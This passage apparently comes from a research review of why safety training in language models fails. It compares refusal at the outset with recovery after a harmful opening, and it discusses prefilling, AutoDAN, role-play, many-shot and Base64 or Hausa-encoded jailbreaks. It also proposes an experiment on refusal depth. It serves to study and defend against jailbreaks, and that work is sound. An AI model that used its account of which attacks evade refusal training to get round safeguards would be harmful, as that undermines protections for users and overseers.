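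Attack success rates alone can't show whether training made a model more likely to refuse at the outset or more likely to switch to refusing after it has started to comply. Halving the chance of a non-refusing opening lowers an attack's success rate exactly as much as halving the chance of harm after such an opening, but only the second change means the model has learned to reverse course. Telling them apart requires counting initial refusals and later reversals separately, as Qi and colleagues did for suffixes but most later studies did not.

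It would also be a mistake to reject the early-token explanation because a remedy failed. Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma still complied with many 500-token prefills, so it may have failed against AutoDAN only because the training did not go deep enough. This objection applies less to the four-model comparison, where recovery training almost eliminated successful prefilling attacks. But the model practiced recovering only from the first 20 to 25 tokens of plain harmful answers, so it may never have learned to recover from a harmful answer written as code.

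A controlled experiment would train several copies of one model on the same harmful requests, refusals and harmless data, for the same amount of time, varying only where in the answer the refusal begins. If shallowness causes the failures, the copies with later refusals should better resist role-play, many-shot and encoded attacks, even though none of them saw such prompts in training. If mismatched generalization causes them, moving the refusals should matter little, and another set of copies, trained to refuse role-play or encoded prompts from the first token of the answer, should do better. The role-play training by Li, Wen and colleagues already suggests mismatched generalization, but it didn't vary refusal depth.

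The experiment would also need a check that the training worked. The researchers could start the answer to a role-play or encoded prompt with a harmful opening and see whether the model goes back to refusing. If it does, and the original attack still succeeds about as often as before, that is evidence against the strong claim for that attack. If it doesn't, the training was too narrow to test the claim. The researchers should also compare the copies at equal rates of refusing harmless requests in the same form as the attack, whether role-play, runs of examples, Base64 or Hausa. The four-model comparison comes closest to this design, but it lacks both the check and the harmless code prompts.
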